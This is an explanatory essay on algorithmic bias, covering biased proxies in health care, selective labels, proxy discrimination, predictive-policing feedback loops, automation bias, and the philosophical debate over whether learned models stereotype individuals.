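Accuracy has improved since 2019. In a 2026 presentation, Grother, who leads NIST's tests, showed large gains between 2017 and 2026 and warned that some users still run old algorithms. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that the gaps between groups were shrinking among the newest entries in NIST's separate test of programs that estimate a person's age.

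### Measurement bias

Developers can rarely record exactly what they care about, so they use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. A college that wants successful students may predict their grades. Measurement bias arises when the proxy is a poor match for the real aim, especially if the match is worse for some groups than for others. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a company that counts mistakes at several factories but inspects one more often than the others. Workers at that factory will appear more careless even if they aren't.

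*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed how much harm a proxy can do. It examined a commercial program that hospitals used to find patients with complex health needs, who would then get extra help such as more attention from nurses. The program gave each patient a risk score without using race. At the hospital studied, patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, while those above the 55th were referred to their doctor for consideration, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare.

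Obermeyer and colleagues used the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients to check how ill people with the same score were, and found that Black patients were considerably sicker. Among patients the program rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

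The bias came from the label the program was trained to predict, which was the cost of a patient's care. This label assumed that sicker people cost more, but American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, partly because Black patients have less access to care. As *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes, the program predicted costs equally well for both groups, so an ordinary test of accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

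A simple count would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients were about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, which might suggest that the system favoured them. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated what the share should have been by simulating the replacement of healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the same score. This raised the Black share of those who qualified to 46.5%.

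They also trained new models on the same information, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. That number includes only conditions a doctor has diagnosed, and people with poor access to care have more undiagnosed illness, so it may still understate Black patients' needs, though by less than cost does.

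The program's maker repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias, Becker's Hospital Review reports. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the company then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%. The original study covered one program at one hospital, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) points out. The company's national figures show that the bias was not confined to that hospital, but they do not establish how common it is in other programs. Such tools are applied to about 200 million Americans a year, according to industry estimates in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026).

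Measurement bias can affect features as well as labels. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) examined a model of cancer risk that used family history. Medical records miss more of this history for Black patients, so "no family history" is weaker evidence of low risk for them. A model that ignored race treated the entry as equally informative for everyone and underestimated Black patients' risk. Adding race to the model raised Black participants' share of the half rated most at risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. Other differences between the groups may have contributed, but leaving race out did not make the model fair.

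### Why more data cures only one of them

Suresh and Guttag imagine two colleagues at a hospital. One builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. The other builds a model to rate applicants for laboratory jobs, using scores that people had given to past applicants, and finds that it rates women lower. He adds many more women to the data, but the model still rates women lower because the new records contain the same prejudiced scores.

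Suppose that 40% of the patients in some group need extra care, and a hospital estimates this share from 100 of their records. The estimate will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. With 10,000 records it will typically be off by about half a point, so collecting more data largely removes the error.

Now suppose the records show the need for care in only six out of ten patients who have it. The estimate will centre on 24% instead of 40%. With 100 records it will typically lie within about 4 points of 24%, and with 10,000 within less than half a point. Adding records makes the estimate more precise but still about 16 points too low, so the hospital has to change what it records to correct the error.

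More data doesn't fix historical bias either, but for a different reason. More records from the racist university would only confirm that fewer of its minority students graduate, since the records are accurate and the fault is in the university.

Some evidence from language models also suggests that more training text is not enough to remove stereotyped associations. If it were enough, one would expect larger models to have weaker associations, but Bai and colleagues found that they tended to have stronger ones. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* that models link a Dutch street language with people from migrant families, as Dutch speakers do, and that the link is stronger in larger and newer models. However, size is only a rough guide to the amount of training text, and these models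 differ in other ways too.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Some gaps in the data come from the decisions the system is supposed to improve. The German loan records, for example, cover only people who got a loan, and an employer sees how well applicants work only if it hires them. In 2017 Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem. It resembles representation bias, but collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help, because the people the bank turned away will be missing from those too.

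The resulting errors can run in either direction. Suppose two groups of applicants are equally able, but interviewers hold group B to a much higher standard.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would do well if hired | 600 | 600 |
| Hired | 500 | 100 |
| Hired and did well | 350 | 90 |

Suppose an employer trains a model only on the people it hired, of whom 70% in group A and 90% in group B succeeded. The model will overrate group B, because that group's weaker applicants were never hired. If the employer instead uses "was hired" as the label, the rates are 50% for group A and 10% for group B, and the model will reproduce the interviewers' prejudice. The same history can therefore make either group look better, depending on how the employer treats the missing outcomes.

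Counting unknown outcomes as negative can bias data, as police searches illustrate. Suppose 5% of drivers in each of two groups carry something illegal, and the police randomly search 10% of the first group and 20% of the second. They will find something illegal on 0.5% of all drivers in the first group and 1% in the second. Counting the unsearched drivers as innocent makes the second group appear to offend twice as often as the first.

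Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial way around the problem for American bail decisions, where a court learns whether defendants will return for trial only if a judge releases them. Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 similar cases, and the more lenient one releases 900 people while the stricter one releases 800. Researchers can take the 900, whose outcomes are known, and use a model to remove the 100 with the highest predicted risk. They then compare the remaining 800 with the 800 the stricter judge released. If fewer of the model's 800 fail to return, the model chose whom to detain better than the stricter judge did. The comparison is fair only if the court assigns cases to judges roughly at random, and it doesn't cover the people whom even the lenient judge kept in jail.

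A more direct remedy is to make some decisions at random. A bank could lend to a few of the applicants it would normally refuse, and accept the losses in order to learn about such applicants. Courts could not responsibly release dangerous defendants as an experiment, but some agencies can tolerate the consequences of random decisions. The American tax authority audits a random sample of returns, so that its data on tax evasion does not come only from people it already suspected.

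## Bias that arises in learning and in use

Even with perfect records, a bank must decide which features a model may use and what the model should be good at, and later where to apply it and how far to trust it. Any of these choices can make the results less equal.

### Why deleting race or sex is not enough

Few researchers recommend blindness, which means deleting the sensitive attribute from the data as a precaution against bias. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) explains that a learning system can effectively recreate the missing attribute from the features that remain.

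A hypothetical lender has received 100 applications from each of two groups. Most of group A lives in the north of the city and most of group B in the south. In the past, the lender approved 60% of group A and 30% of group B, regardless of where they lived.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants from group A | 80 | 20 |
| Applicants from group B | 20 | 80 |
| Approved from group A | 48 | 12 |
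| Approved from group B | 6 | 24 |
| Approval rate | 54% | 36% |

A model given only the postcode learns the two rates in the last row. If the lender approves everyone who scores above 50%, it accepts all the northerners and none of the southerners, which is 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The gap between the groups grows from 30 percentage points under the old decisions to 60, although the model has no record of anyone's group.

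The cut-off causes most of the harm. Group A scores 50.4% on average and group B 39.6%, a difference of only 11 points. If the lender instead approved applicants at random, each with a probability equal to their score, the gap in approvals would also be 11 points. The cut-off accepts everyone in one district and rejects everyone in the other. Hiding the group from the model did narrow the gap, since a model that knew the group would give scores of 60% and 30%, and the same cut-off would then accept all of group A and nobody from group B.

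Deleting the postcode as well may not help much, because other features can together reveal the group even if none of them looks suspicious by itself. If three features each indicate the right group 80% of the time, independently of one another, the majority of the three will be right about 90% of the time.

Features like these are also called proxies, though in a different sense from the cost of care that stood in for illness. A postcode is a proxy for race because it carries information about race, whether or not anyone chose it for that reason. A learning procedure selects whatever best predicts the label, so when a filter excludes race, the next best predictor is often a feature correlated with race. Johnson, the philosopher who defends the functional account of bias, calls this the Proxy Problem. Hellman (2025) adds in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* that banning these features one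 by one only makes the procedure select others that predict slightly less well.

### The price of removing proxies

Decisions are likely to become less accurate as a decision-maker removes more of the features that are related to a sensitive attribute. Johnson argues that the best available predictors are often proxies for that attribute, because past injustice has affected so much of what a model can use. For example, a philosophy department that wants to be fair to women might remove the names from job applications and judge candidates by their publications. But women write only about 14–16% of the papers in philosophy journals, although they make up about a quarter of philosophy faculty, so the publication record is also a proxy for sex. If the department ignores publications, it loses a reasonable guide to who will do well.

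The lender faces the same choice. A rule based on the group would match 65% of the lender's past decisions, and the postcode rule would match 59%. Without either feature, the best rule is to refuse everyone, which would match 55%.

However, these percentages measure agreement with the old decisions. If the lender turned down good applicants from group B out of prejudice, a model that disagrees with the lender more often may be better at finding people who will repay. The loss of accuracy is real only if the label is sound. Johnson accepts a version of this point, noting that the usual measures of academic success contain contestable ideas about merit, and that a forced choice between inclusion and excellence probably depends on too narrow an idea of excellence. The dilemma is therefore stronger when the label records a fact such as repayment than when it records somebody's opinion.

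Johnson concludes that the problem has no purely algorithmic solution. One response is to change the pattern that the model learns. A model trained on past American presidents would learn that people who dress in a feminine way are not presidential. It would stop learning this if enough women had held the office, but the bias is part of the reason they have not. Johnson favours another response, without working it out, which is to give the program the sensitive attribute openly so that it can counterbalance the proxies. The cancer-risk model improved in this way when its developers added race, though the law may forbid using such attributes in lending or hiring.

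### When a feature counts as a proxy

Almost every feature has some correlation with race or sex, and a rule against all of them would leave nothing to predict with. Lawyers and philosophers have therefore tried to say which correlated features deserve the same suspicion as the attribute itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four accounts:

- The feature is strongly correlated with the attribute.
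- It predicts the outcome only because it is correlated with the attribute. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz defend this view.
- It picks out the people it does because of past discrimination against them.
- Someone chose it in order to select for or against people with the attribute.

They give different answers in three standard cases. In the first, a bank's model uses postcodes. In the second, a life insurer is barred from using genetic tests, but its model uses membership in a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. The third is *Feeney*, a 1979 Supreme Court case about a Massachusetts law that favoured veterans for state jobs when 97.7% of veterans were men.

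| Account | Postcode and race | Support group and genetic risk | Veteran status and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong correlation | Yes, in a segregated city | Probably | Unclear |
| Predicts only through the attribute | No | Yes | Does not apply |
| Explained by past discrimination | Yes | No | Plausibly |
| Chosen for the link | No | No | No, the Court held |

The postcode fails the second test because it also reflects wealth and income, which predict repayment among people of the same race. The support group fails the third because people with an inherited disease would seek each other's company even in a just society. It is unclear whether veteran status passes the first test, because nearly all veterans were men but many men were not veterans. The Court considered only intention, and found that the legislature had passed the law despite its effect on women, not because of it. By that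 standard, learned models would hardly ever use proxies, since their developers rarely tell them to exclude anyone.

Computer scientists usually separate what a feature could reveal from what a model does with it. Tschantz calls the first "capacity" and the second "proxy use", and treats both as matters of degree. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, propose a test of each for European discrimination law. The lender's postcode has high capacity, since it identifies the group 80% of the time, and the model uses it, since changing an applicant's postcode changes the decision. It would still not count as a proxy under the definition in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), which requires that a proxy predict the attribute perfectly as well as affect the output. Tschantz warns that a weaker requirement could let auditors go "proxy fishing"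 and accuse almost any feature of being a proxy.

Hellman thinks that all these accounts describe ways people use the word, and that no fact about proxies could show which is right. In her view, calling a feature a proxy means that it should be treated as if it were the protected attribute. A bank that uses a proxy for race must then meet the heavier burden of justification that applies to race, which it may or may not be able to do. Which features count as proxies depends on why the law protects race and sex. Johnson disagrees, and has since defended a version of the historical account as the correct description of what proxies are. This version requires no current correlation. Hellman objects that Johnson tests the theory by asking which cases feel morally dubious, and so may be describing a moral idea.

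The choice of account has practical consequences. In July 2025 the US Attorney General advised universities that it is unlawful to adopt neutral criteria such as "lived experience" with the intention of favouring a protected group. On the intention account, a preference for students whose parents did not go to college could be a proxy for race, but a postcode that a bank's model learned to use without anyone intending it would not be.

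### What the learning procedure rewards

The aim that developers set for a model can be enough to make it serve one group badly, even without proxies. For example, two rules might be used to classify 1,000 people, of whom 900 belong to group A and 100 to group B.

| | Right for group A | Right for group B | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided rule | 95% (855) | 60% (60) | 91.5% |
| Even rule | 90% (810) | 90% (90) | 90% |

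A procedure that maximizes overall accuracy will select the lopsided rule. Compared with the even rule, the lopsided rule makes 45 fewer mistakes in group A and 30 more in group B, so it makes 15 fewer in total, even though four in ten members of group B now get the wrong result. The even rule would be more accurate overall only if group B made up more than a seventh of the data.

Three of the seven sources of harm that Suresh and Guttag list can produce such a result. Aggregation bias comes from using one model for groups that need different ones. With a separate rule for each group, developers might get 95% of group A and 90% of group B right, or 94.5% overall, which is better than either rule in the table. A single rule does badly when the same feature means different things in different groups. For example, researchers studying Twitter posts by young people involved with gangs in Chicago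 hired people from the community to interpret the posts. Some lines that a general language tool might classify as threats were lyrics by a local rapper, and some emojis had a local meaning. Leaving group membership out of a model to prevent one kind of bias can therefore cause another, because the model cannot make such distinctions.

Learning bias comes from training choices that widen the differences between groups. Maximizing overall accuracy is one such choice. If the developers instead averaged the accuracy of the two groups, counting each equally, the lopsided rule would score 77.5% and the even rule 90%. Aims that have nothing to do with groups can also have this effect. To protect privacy, some developers limit how much a model can reveal about any single person in its training data, but this also reduces the influence of uncommon cases, so the model performs worse on them. Shrinking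 a model to make it cheaper to run has a similar effect, because a small model keeps mainly what it learned about the most frequent features.

Evaluation bias arises when the test set is unrepresentative. If only 20 of the 1,000 people in a test set belong to group B, the lopsided rule scores 94.3% and looks even better. Many developers compare their models on the same public test sets, so a set with few members of group B rewards all of them for neglecting that group. Reporting accuracy for each group would expose the problem here, but accuracy does not separate false positives from false negatives, and people disagree about which matter more. In Suresh and Guttag's example of predictive policing, the police may mostly want to avoid missing dangerous people, while residents may mostly want to avoid false accusations.

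### Can an algorithm be biased, or only its data?

In June 2020, people on Twitter shared a picture made by software that sharpens blurred photographs. The software had turned a blurred but recognizable Barack Obama into a white man with blue eyes. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He wrote that the developers had trained the system on mainly white faces, and that the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, one of the two researchers behind the *Gender Shades* audit, was his main opponent in the heated argument that followed.

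LeCun's sentence doesn't literally say that data are the only source of bias, but he had argued before that the remedy is to correct the data. Many in the field go further and hold that an algorithm cannot be biased, because algorithms are mathematics. Stinson (2022) disputes this in *Fuck the Algorithm* and attributes part of the disagreement to different meanings of "algorithm". Nobody thinks addition is biased, and hardly anyone denies that a complete system for screening job applicants can be. Stinson uses the word for something in between, a set of rules for a particular task. Such rules can suit one task and be unfair in another. Alphabetical order, for example, is harmless for a queue but not for rationing something scarce.

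Stinson's best technical cases involve data that have no faults. One is k-means, a standard method of sorting points into a chosen number of clusters. It places the cluster centres so that the points are as close to them as possible in total. Imagine a council with complete and correct records that uses this principle to place two clinics. Fifty people live at the west end of a town, fifty at the east end 10 km away, and forty in a village 10 km further east. With a clinic at each end of the town, the villagers travel 400 km in total and the townspeople nothing. With one clinic in the middle of the town and one in the village, the townspeople travel 500 km in total, so the council chooses the first plan. Every villager then travels 10 km, whereas nobody would travel more than 5 km under the other plan. A different objective, such as keeping the worst-off group's average journey short, would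 have led the council to choose the other plan.

Many recommendation services suggest films that similar users have liked, so they never suggest a new film that nobody has rated, and they suggest popular films more often than their users' tastes justify. Films made by and for minorities can lose viewers as a result, which keeps their ratings scarce.

Stinson's third case is the one the students were protesting about. After Britain cancelled its A-level exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, a model adjusted teachers' grades to match earlier years. It tied each school's results so closely to its record that no student could get an A* at a school where nobody had earned one before. On average, grades fell at state schools in poor areas and rose at private schools. This is partly a case of historical bias, as a defender of LeCun could point out, because the schools' records reflected an unequal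 society. But another model could have used the same records and still left room for an exceptional student at an ordinary school.

Changing the data can change who loses, as LeCun says, and so can changing the objective while the data stay the same, as his opponents say. For the face-sharpening software, more varied photographs were the natural remedy. In Stinson's cases the bias depends on the data and the objective together. The council's method would have been fair to the villagers if they had lived as near as everyone else, but the council cannot change where they live. This matters for responsibility, because an engineer who believes that only data can be biased has no reason to examine the objective, and an institution can use the supposed neutrality of mathematics as an excuse. Leaders of Stanford's hospital blamed the algorithm in December 2020 when the first round of vaccinations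 left out junior doctors who treated Covid patients but included senior staff who saw no patients.

### A new place, a new purpose or a later year

Danks and London use the term "transfer-context bias" for failures that come from using a system outside its intended setting, like that of the London car in Paris. A less obvious case is a rural clinic using a research hospital's system for allocating care. The patients are different, so the predictions will be less accurate, and if the system's advice depends on equipment and staff that the clinic lacks, it may also be unjust. If the developers had meant the system for rural clinics, the same failure would count as a fault in the training data. The distinction helps establish whether the developers should have collected other data or the clinic should not have used the system.

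Deployment bias can also arise when a system is used in the same place but for a new purpose. Suresh and Guttag's main example is the risk score in American criminal courts. Developers built these scores to predict whether a person will commit another crime, but some courts have used them to help decide the length of a sentence. A sentence is also supposed to reflect blame, and a person who is more likely to reoffend isn't always more to blame. Being young, for instance, raises the predicted risk, but many people see youth as a reason for leniency. Even a perfectly accurate score would therefore lead to unjust sentences if judges took it as a measure of what people deserve.

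Data drift is change over time in the cases a model handles. The mix of people may change, or a feature may come to mean something else, as the recorded facts about American mortgage borrowers did when lenders stopped checking them carefully. Drift can create a new inequality between groups. For example, a model might learn that 20% of borrowers with a recent gap in employment default. An epidemic then closes a city's restaurants, leaving thousands of reliable waiters and cooks with such a gap. The true default rate for people with gaps drops to 10%, but the model still predicts 20%. If most of the city's restaurant workers are young or foreign-born, those groups bear most of the error.

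### Feedback loops

The lender in that example may never discover the mistake, because refused applicants leave no record of repayment. A feedback loop arises when a system's output influences the data it later learns from. The most carefully analysed case is predictive policing, the use of past crime records to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces it to a model simple enough for exact proofs.

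The model is an urn with balls of two colours. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in, say, the harbour district, and black balls for those in the station district. Each morning the police draw a ball, send their one officer to the matching district, and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, the police add another ball of the same colour. The district with more recorded crime therefore gets more patrols, and crimes are recorded only where police patrol.

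Suppose first that crime is equally common in both districts. The process still does not tend towards the equal division of police time that one would hope for. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run division is equally likely, so there is an even chance that one district will end up with more than three quarters of the patrols. If it starts with 200 red balls and 100 black ones, perhaps because the police used to visit the harbour more, the harbour will keep close to two thirds of the patrols indefinitely. New data never correct the old imbalance, because the police collect them in proportion to it.

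Now suppose an officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to the harbour and 11% of visits to the station. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would give the station 52% of them, but Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the station gets them all. On average, a visit to the station adds slightly more to the record than a visit to the harbour, which leads to more visits to the station, and nothing offsets this.

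The urn can take a very long time to reach that outcome. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, by a rough calculation, it takes about 2.9 million patrols before the station gets even twice as many as the harbour. If the crime rates are 10% and 20%, the station's share reaches nine tenths after about 48,000 patrols, which a large police force could complete within a year or two. Real programs may also get stuck sooner than the urn. PredPol, which the Los Angeles police used, sent officers to the places with the highest predictions instead of spreading them in proportion to the predictions, much as the lender's cut-off favoured the north.

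Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby. The table uses Ensign and colleagues' formula to show how the station district's final share of patrols depends on the weight the system gives to crimes that officers discover themselves.

| Weight of discovered crimes | Crime rates 10% and 11% | Crime rates 10% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 67% |
| Half | 54% | 73% |
| Nine tenths | 62% | 91% |
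| All | 100% | 100% |

The figures in the top row are proportional to crime. Reports weaken the feedback loop a great deal but do not remove it. Its severity depends on the kind of crime, because victims report most burglaries while the police discover most drug offences themselves. The calculation also assumes that people in both districts are equally willing to call the police. Ensign and colleagues show that the police can prevent a runaway loop by adjusting the data before the program uses them. The adjustment aims to give ten discoveries in a hundred visits the same weight as one in ten.

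The evidence from more realistic settings is mixed. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated PredPol's effect on drug policing in Oakland and found that it would repeatedly send officers back to the same neighbourhoods, far out of proportion to estimated drug use. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated three systems using crime data from Baltimore. Bias grew in most scenarios, but less steadily than in the urn model. It could subside when the pattern of reported crime shifted and then grow again, and the three systems responded differently. In a field experiment in Los Angeles, published in 2018, Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues compared days when officers followed an algorithm's map with days when they followed a human analyst's, and found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests. Two of the researchers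 had co-founded PredPol. More importantly, analysts who work from the same records can reproduce the same feedback loop, so both sets of maps could have been biased even though the algorithm did no worse than the analysts in the short run.

### People who trust the output too much

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice even when one's own judgement or other evidence contradicts it. Many organizations have a person make the final decision, partly in the hope that the person will catch the system's mistakes, but automation bias can lead that person to follow a model's biased advice.

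Kyra Wilson and colleagues tested this for hiring in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people to choose candidates for various jobs, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. The résumés were of similar quality, but names and memberships suggested whether a candidate was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Without advice, or with advice that showed no racial preference, participants chose all groups equally often. When the advice favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Following the advice was never an obvious mistake, since the candidates were about equally good. The bias was visible only across many choices, so a manager who checks recommendations one at a time would have difficulty noticing it.

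People also follow advice that is plainly wrong. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced gave the right grade 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell less, from 82% to 46%.

People may overrule a system selectively, so encouraging them to do it more often is not a safe remedy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Alex Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges could overrule a recommendation based on a risk score. They were more likely to overrule the recommendation and demand cash bail when the defendant was Black.

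Bias can also arise when users misunderstand what a score means. Danks and London imagine a monitoring system that gives each person a "surveillance value". The number might express how likely the person is to be doing something wrong, how closely they resemble past offenders, or how unsure the system is about who they are. If it expresses uncertainty but a user reads it as the likelihood of wrongdoing, the user will treat people as suspects because little is known about them. Suresh and Guttag recommend models that people can interpret, and displays that show how uncertain a prediction is. Wilson and colleagues found that people who took a short test of their unconscious associations before choosing job candidates were 13% more likely to pick those who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

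## Learned patterns and the stereotyping of individuals

A recruiter who thinks women are bad at mathematics and a model trained on past hiring decisions may reject the same applicant. A common defence of the model is that it only detects patterns, whereas the recruiter stereotypes. Whether this defence succeeds depends on what stereotyping is and what is wrong with it.

### Stereotyping, prejudice and two kinds of discrimination

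In *Stereotyping as Discrimination*, the philosopher Erin Beeghly (2021) distinguishes stereotyping a group from stereotyping an individual. To stereotype a group is to characterize it as a whole, for example as bad with phones. To stereotype an individual is to judge someone by a group that the person belongs to, or seems to belong to. For example, an Apple employee might see an elderly customer and silently assume that the customer can't work a new phone. A panicked parent in an emergency room also stereotypes an individual by assuming that the person in the white coat is a doctor.

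Under this definition, the generalization may be true, the judgement may be friendly, and the group may be a profession as well as a race or a sex. *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?* (Beeghly, 2021) rejects the common view that a stereotype is false by definition. That view is hard to apply in practice, because nobody could tell whether the Apple employee was stereotyping without first testing a large number of elderly customers.

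Prejudice is an attitude towards a group, usually hostile or dismissive, that tends to survive contrary evidence. The parent in the emergency room has a stereotype of doctors but no prejudice about them. According to McKenna's review of *Prejudice*, a 2021 book by the philosopher Endre Begby, prejudiced beliefs are usually false, but people may be justified in holding them. Someone might, for instance, have heard the same thing from everyone they had reason to trust.

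Economists classify discrimination by its motive. In 1957 Gary Becker described taste-based discrimination, in which an employer dislikes dealing with a group and will pay to avoid it. If the distaste amounts to 10%, the employer treats a worker from that group who costs 2,000 a month as if they cost 2,200. The employer will therefore pay up to 2,200 for an equally good worker from another group, and loses money by doing so.

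Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow showed in the early 1970s that discrimination can also occur without dislike. In statistical discrimination, an employer uses a group average to predict something about an individual that the employer can't observe. In Phelps's model, employers give applicants a test that measures ability imperfectly. Suppose luck accounts for half the variation in scores within each group, and average ability is 60 in group A and 50 in group B. The best estimate of an applicant's ability is then the midpoint between their score and their group's average. An applicant from group A who scores 70 gets an estimate of 65, and one from group B with the same score gets 60. An employer who always picks the higher estimate will be right more often than wrong, but the applicant from group B loses the job to someone who did no better on the test. If luck accounted for only a tenth of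 the variation, the estimates would be 69 and 68.

Arrow added that employers' expectations can produce the averages that seem to justify them. If employers expect little of group B, its members gain less from training, fewer of them train, and the expectation comes true. In *Differences That Make a Difference*, Hinsch describes a similar effect among girls, who may be less motivated to acquire the skills for top jobs when they know few women get those jobs.

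A learned model estimates an unseen trait from recorded ones, as Phelps's employer does. It has no dislikes, so it can't have a taste for discrimination, but its labels may record someone else's, as when it learns to predict whom prejudiced interviewers would hire. Both of the economists' categories then apply to one system, with taste-based discrimination describing the people who produced the data and statistical discrimination describing the model.

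### Whether detecting a pattern is stereotyping

The defence of the model can be written as a short argument:

1. To stereotype someone is to apply a belief about a group to one of its members.
2. A learned model has no beliefs about groups. It compares a person with similar past cases on many features.
3. So a learned model does not stereotype.

The first premise fits the obvious cases. Johnson imagines an academic who helps an elderly colleague, Jan, join a Zoom interview, and gives as the reason that elderly people are bad with computers. A second colleague also helps Jan but can't say why, and says she believes elderly people are as good with computers as anyone else. She may unconsciously believe otherwise, but Johnson describes another possibility, modelled on a simple program.

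The program uses k-nearest neighbours, which stores past cases and classifies each new one by a vote among the most similar. Suppose it has a record of people's ages and of whether each was good or bad with computers, and the new person is 71. The five people nearest in age are 66, 69, 70, 74 and 77, and four of them were bad with computers, so the program classifies the new person as bad too. The code measures distances and counts votes, and it contains no rule about the elderly. With other data, the same code could tell skis from snowboards by their length and width. The generalization about old people exists only in how the stored cases are distributed, yet the program classifies people as if it had such a rule. Johnson calls this kind of bias "truly implicit" and suggests that the second colleague may have it too, drawing on remembered encounters with old people without ever having formed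 a view about them.

The pattern may not even be true of old people in general. Johnson imagines a programmer who collects the data at a library on a day when teenagers are there to teach residents of an assisted living facility about social media. The program would work the same way on those records as on a careful sample.

If the second colleague is stereotyping Jan, the first premise is too narrow. Beeghly's definition supports this, since it covers hunches, suspicions and expectations as well as beliefs, and may even cover perception. Beeghly describes a philosopher of Asian descent who grew up being told that her voice was loud, possibly because people who expected Asian women to be soft-spoken heard it as louder than it was.

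A model can treat people according to their group even if it has no mind. Its defenders can reply that hunches and perceptions belong to minds, so a program cannot judge anyone, and they may be right about the word "judge". But Beeghly points out that a law or a company policy can treat groups differently although it does not literally behave in any way. When Sandra Day O'Connor, later a Supreme Court justice, left Stanford Law School in 1952, every firm she called told her that it did not hire women. The firms' policy excluded her even though a policy has no beliefs. A model that an employer uses to sort applicants is much like such a policy.

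The second premise is truer of some models than of others. The German credit scorecard deducts 17 points from anyone without a checking account, so the bank applies a written generalization about a group to each member. A scorecard with a line for age would contain one about old people. A nearest-neighbour program contains no such generalizations, and Johnson thinks large neural networks are also unlikely to contain anything close to an explicit stereotype.

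The premise also depends on the number of features. With age as the only feature, the "similar past cases" are people of about the same age. Adding features makes this comparison group smaller but does not remove it. Twenty yes-or-no features allow more than a million combinations, so a bank with 1,000 past loans will have no exact match for most applicants and must rely on borrowers who resemble them in some ways. Kohl and Eisler (2021), in *The Pixelated Person*, call "personalisation" a misnomer because it always means assessing a person against the attributes of a group and then assigning the person to a very small category.

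Smaller categories can still matter to the people in them. Hinsch describes a neighbourhood where many borrowers default but self-employed women rarely do. A model that has only the address will misjudge these women, but one that also uses their sex and occupation can avoid this. Similarly, in Phelps's example, a better test reduces the weight of the group average. A model with many features may therefore depend less on any one group than the Apple employee does, although its features can also combine to reveal race or sex, which is the Proxy Problem.

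The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen calls a group socially salient if membership in it shapes how people deal with one another in many areas of life. Groups defined by race or sex are salient in this sense, but a group of people who share a postcode, a loan length and a type of phone is not. If only salient groups can be stereotyped, the argument holds for models that sort people into nameless categories but not for the program that classes people by age. On Beeghly's broader definition, it fails for both. But that definition also makes almost every judgement about a stranger a case of stereotyping, so saying that a model stereotypes people is no longer much of a criticism.

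### The case for generalizing

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer accepted that almost everyone stereotypes, and defended the practice in his 2003 book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*. Travellers choose an airline by its safety record, and employers expect good grades from a prestigious university to predict good work. Both generalizations sometimes fail. As Kohl and Eisler explain, Schauer thinks such rules often lead to fewer mistakes than judging case by case, which leaves more room for inconsistency.

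Judging people by their own records alone, which may seem fairer, also requires generalizing. A bank that looks only at an applicant's missed payments has to know how other people who missed payments behaved later. Kohl and Eisler likewise argue that a person's social media posts can't signal depression unless there are other people's posts to compare them with. Judging people by their past also assumes that they won't change. Hinsch observes that "Don't judge me by my group" leads to "Don't judge me by my past", and that neither can be a strict principle of fairness.

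These arguments show that generalizing is not wrong in itself, but they don't show that every generalization is acceptable. Kohl and Eisler themselves require a sound empirical basis, make an exception for historically disadvantaged groups, and regard mistakes as a serious problem in criminal justice.

Schauer's defence also fits simple rules better than learned models. One advantage of simple rules is that people can understand them. Students who know that employers look at grades can work for better ones, or argue that their grades are misleading. They can't do this with a model whose features they don't know. Another advantage is equality, in the sense of ignoring differences between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of airport screening, where everyone's bag is scanned even though some passengers are much less likely than others to be carrying anything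 forbidden. A learned model instead uses whatever differences improve its predictions.

### The claim to be treated as an individual

A chapter of Beeghly's 2025 book *What's Wrong with Stereotyping?* opens with a photograph of Barbara Gittings, an early American gay rights activist, at a rally in the mid-1960s. The federal government was then dismissing gay employees as supposed security threats, and Gittings's sign demanded that homosexuals "be judged as individuals". Philosophers have tried to find a better interpretation of this demand than a ban on ever classifying people by how they look, which would be absurd.

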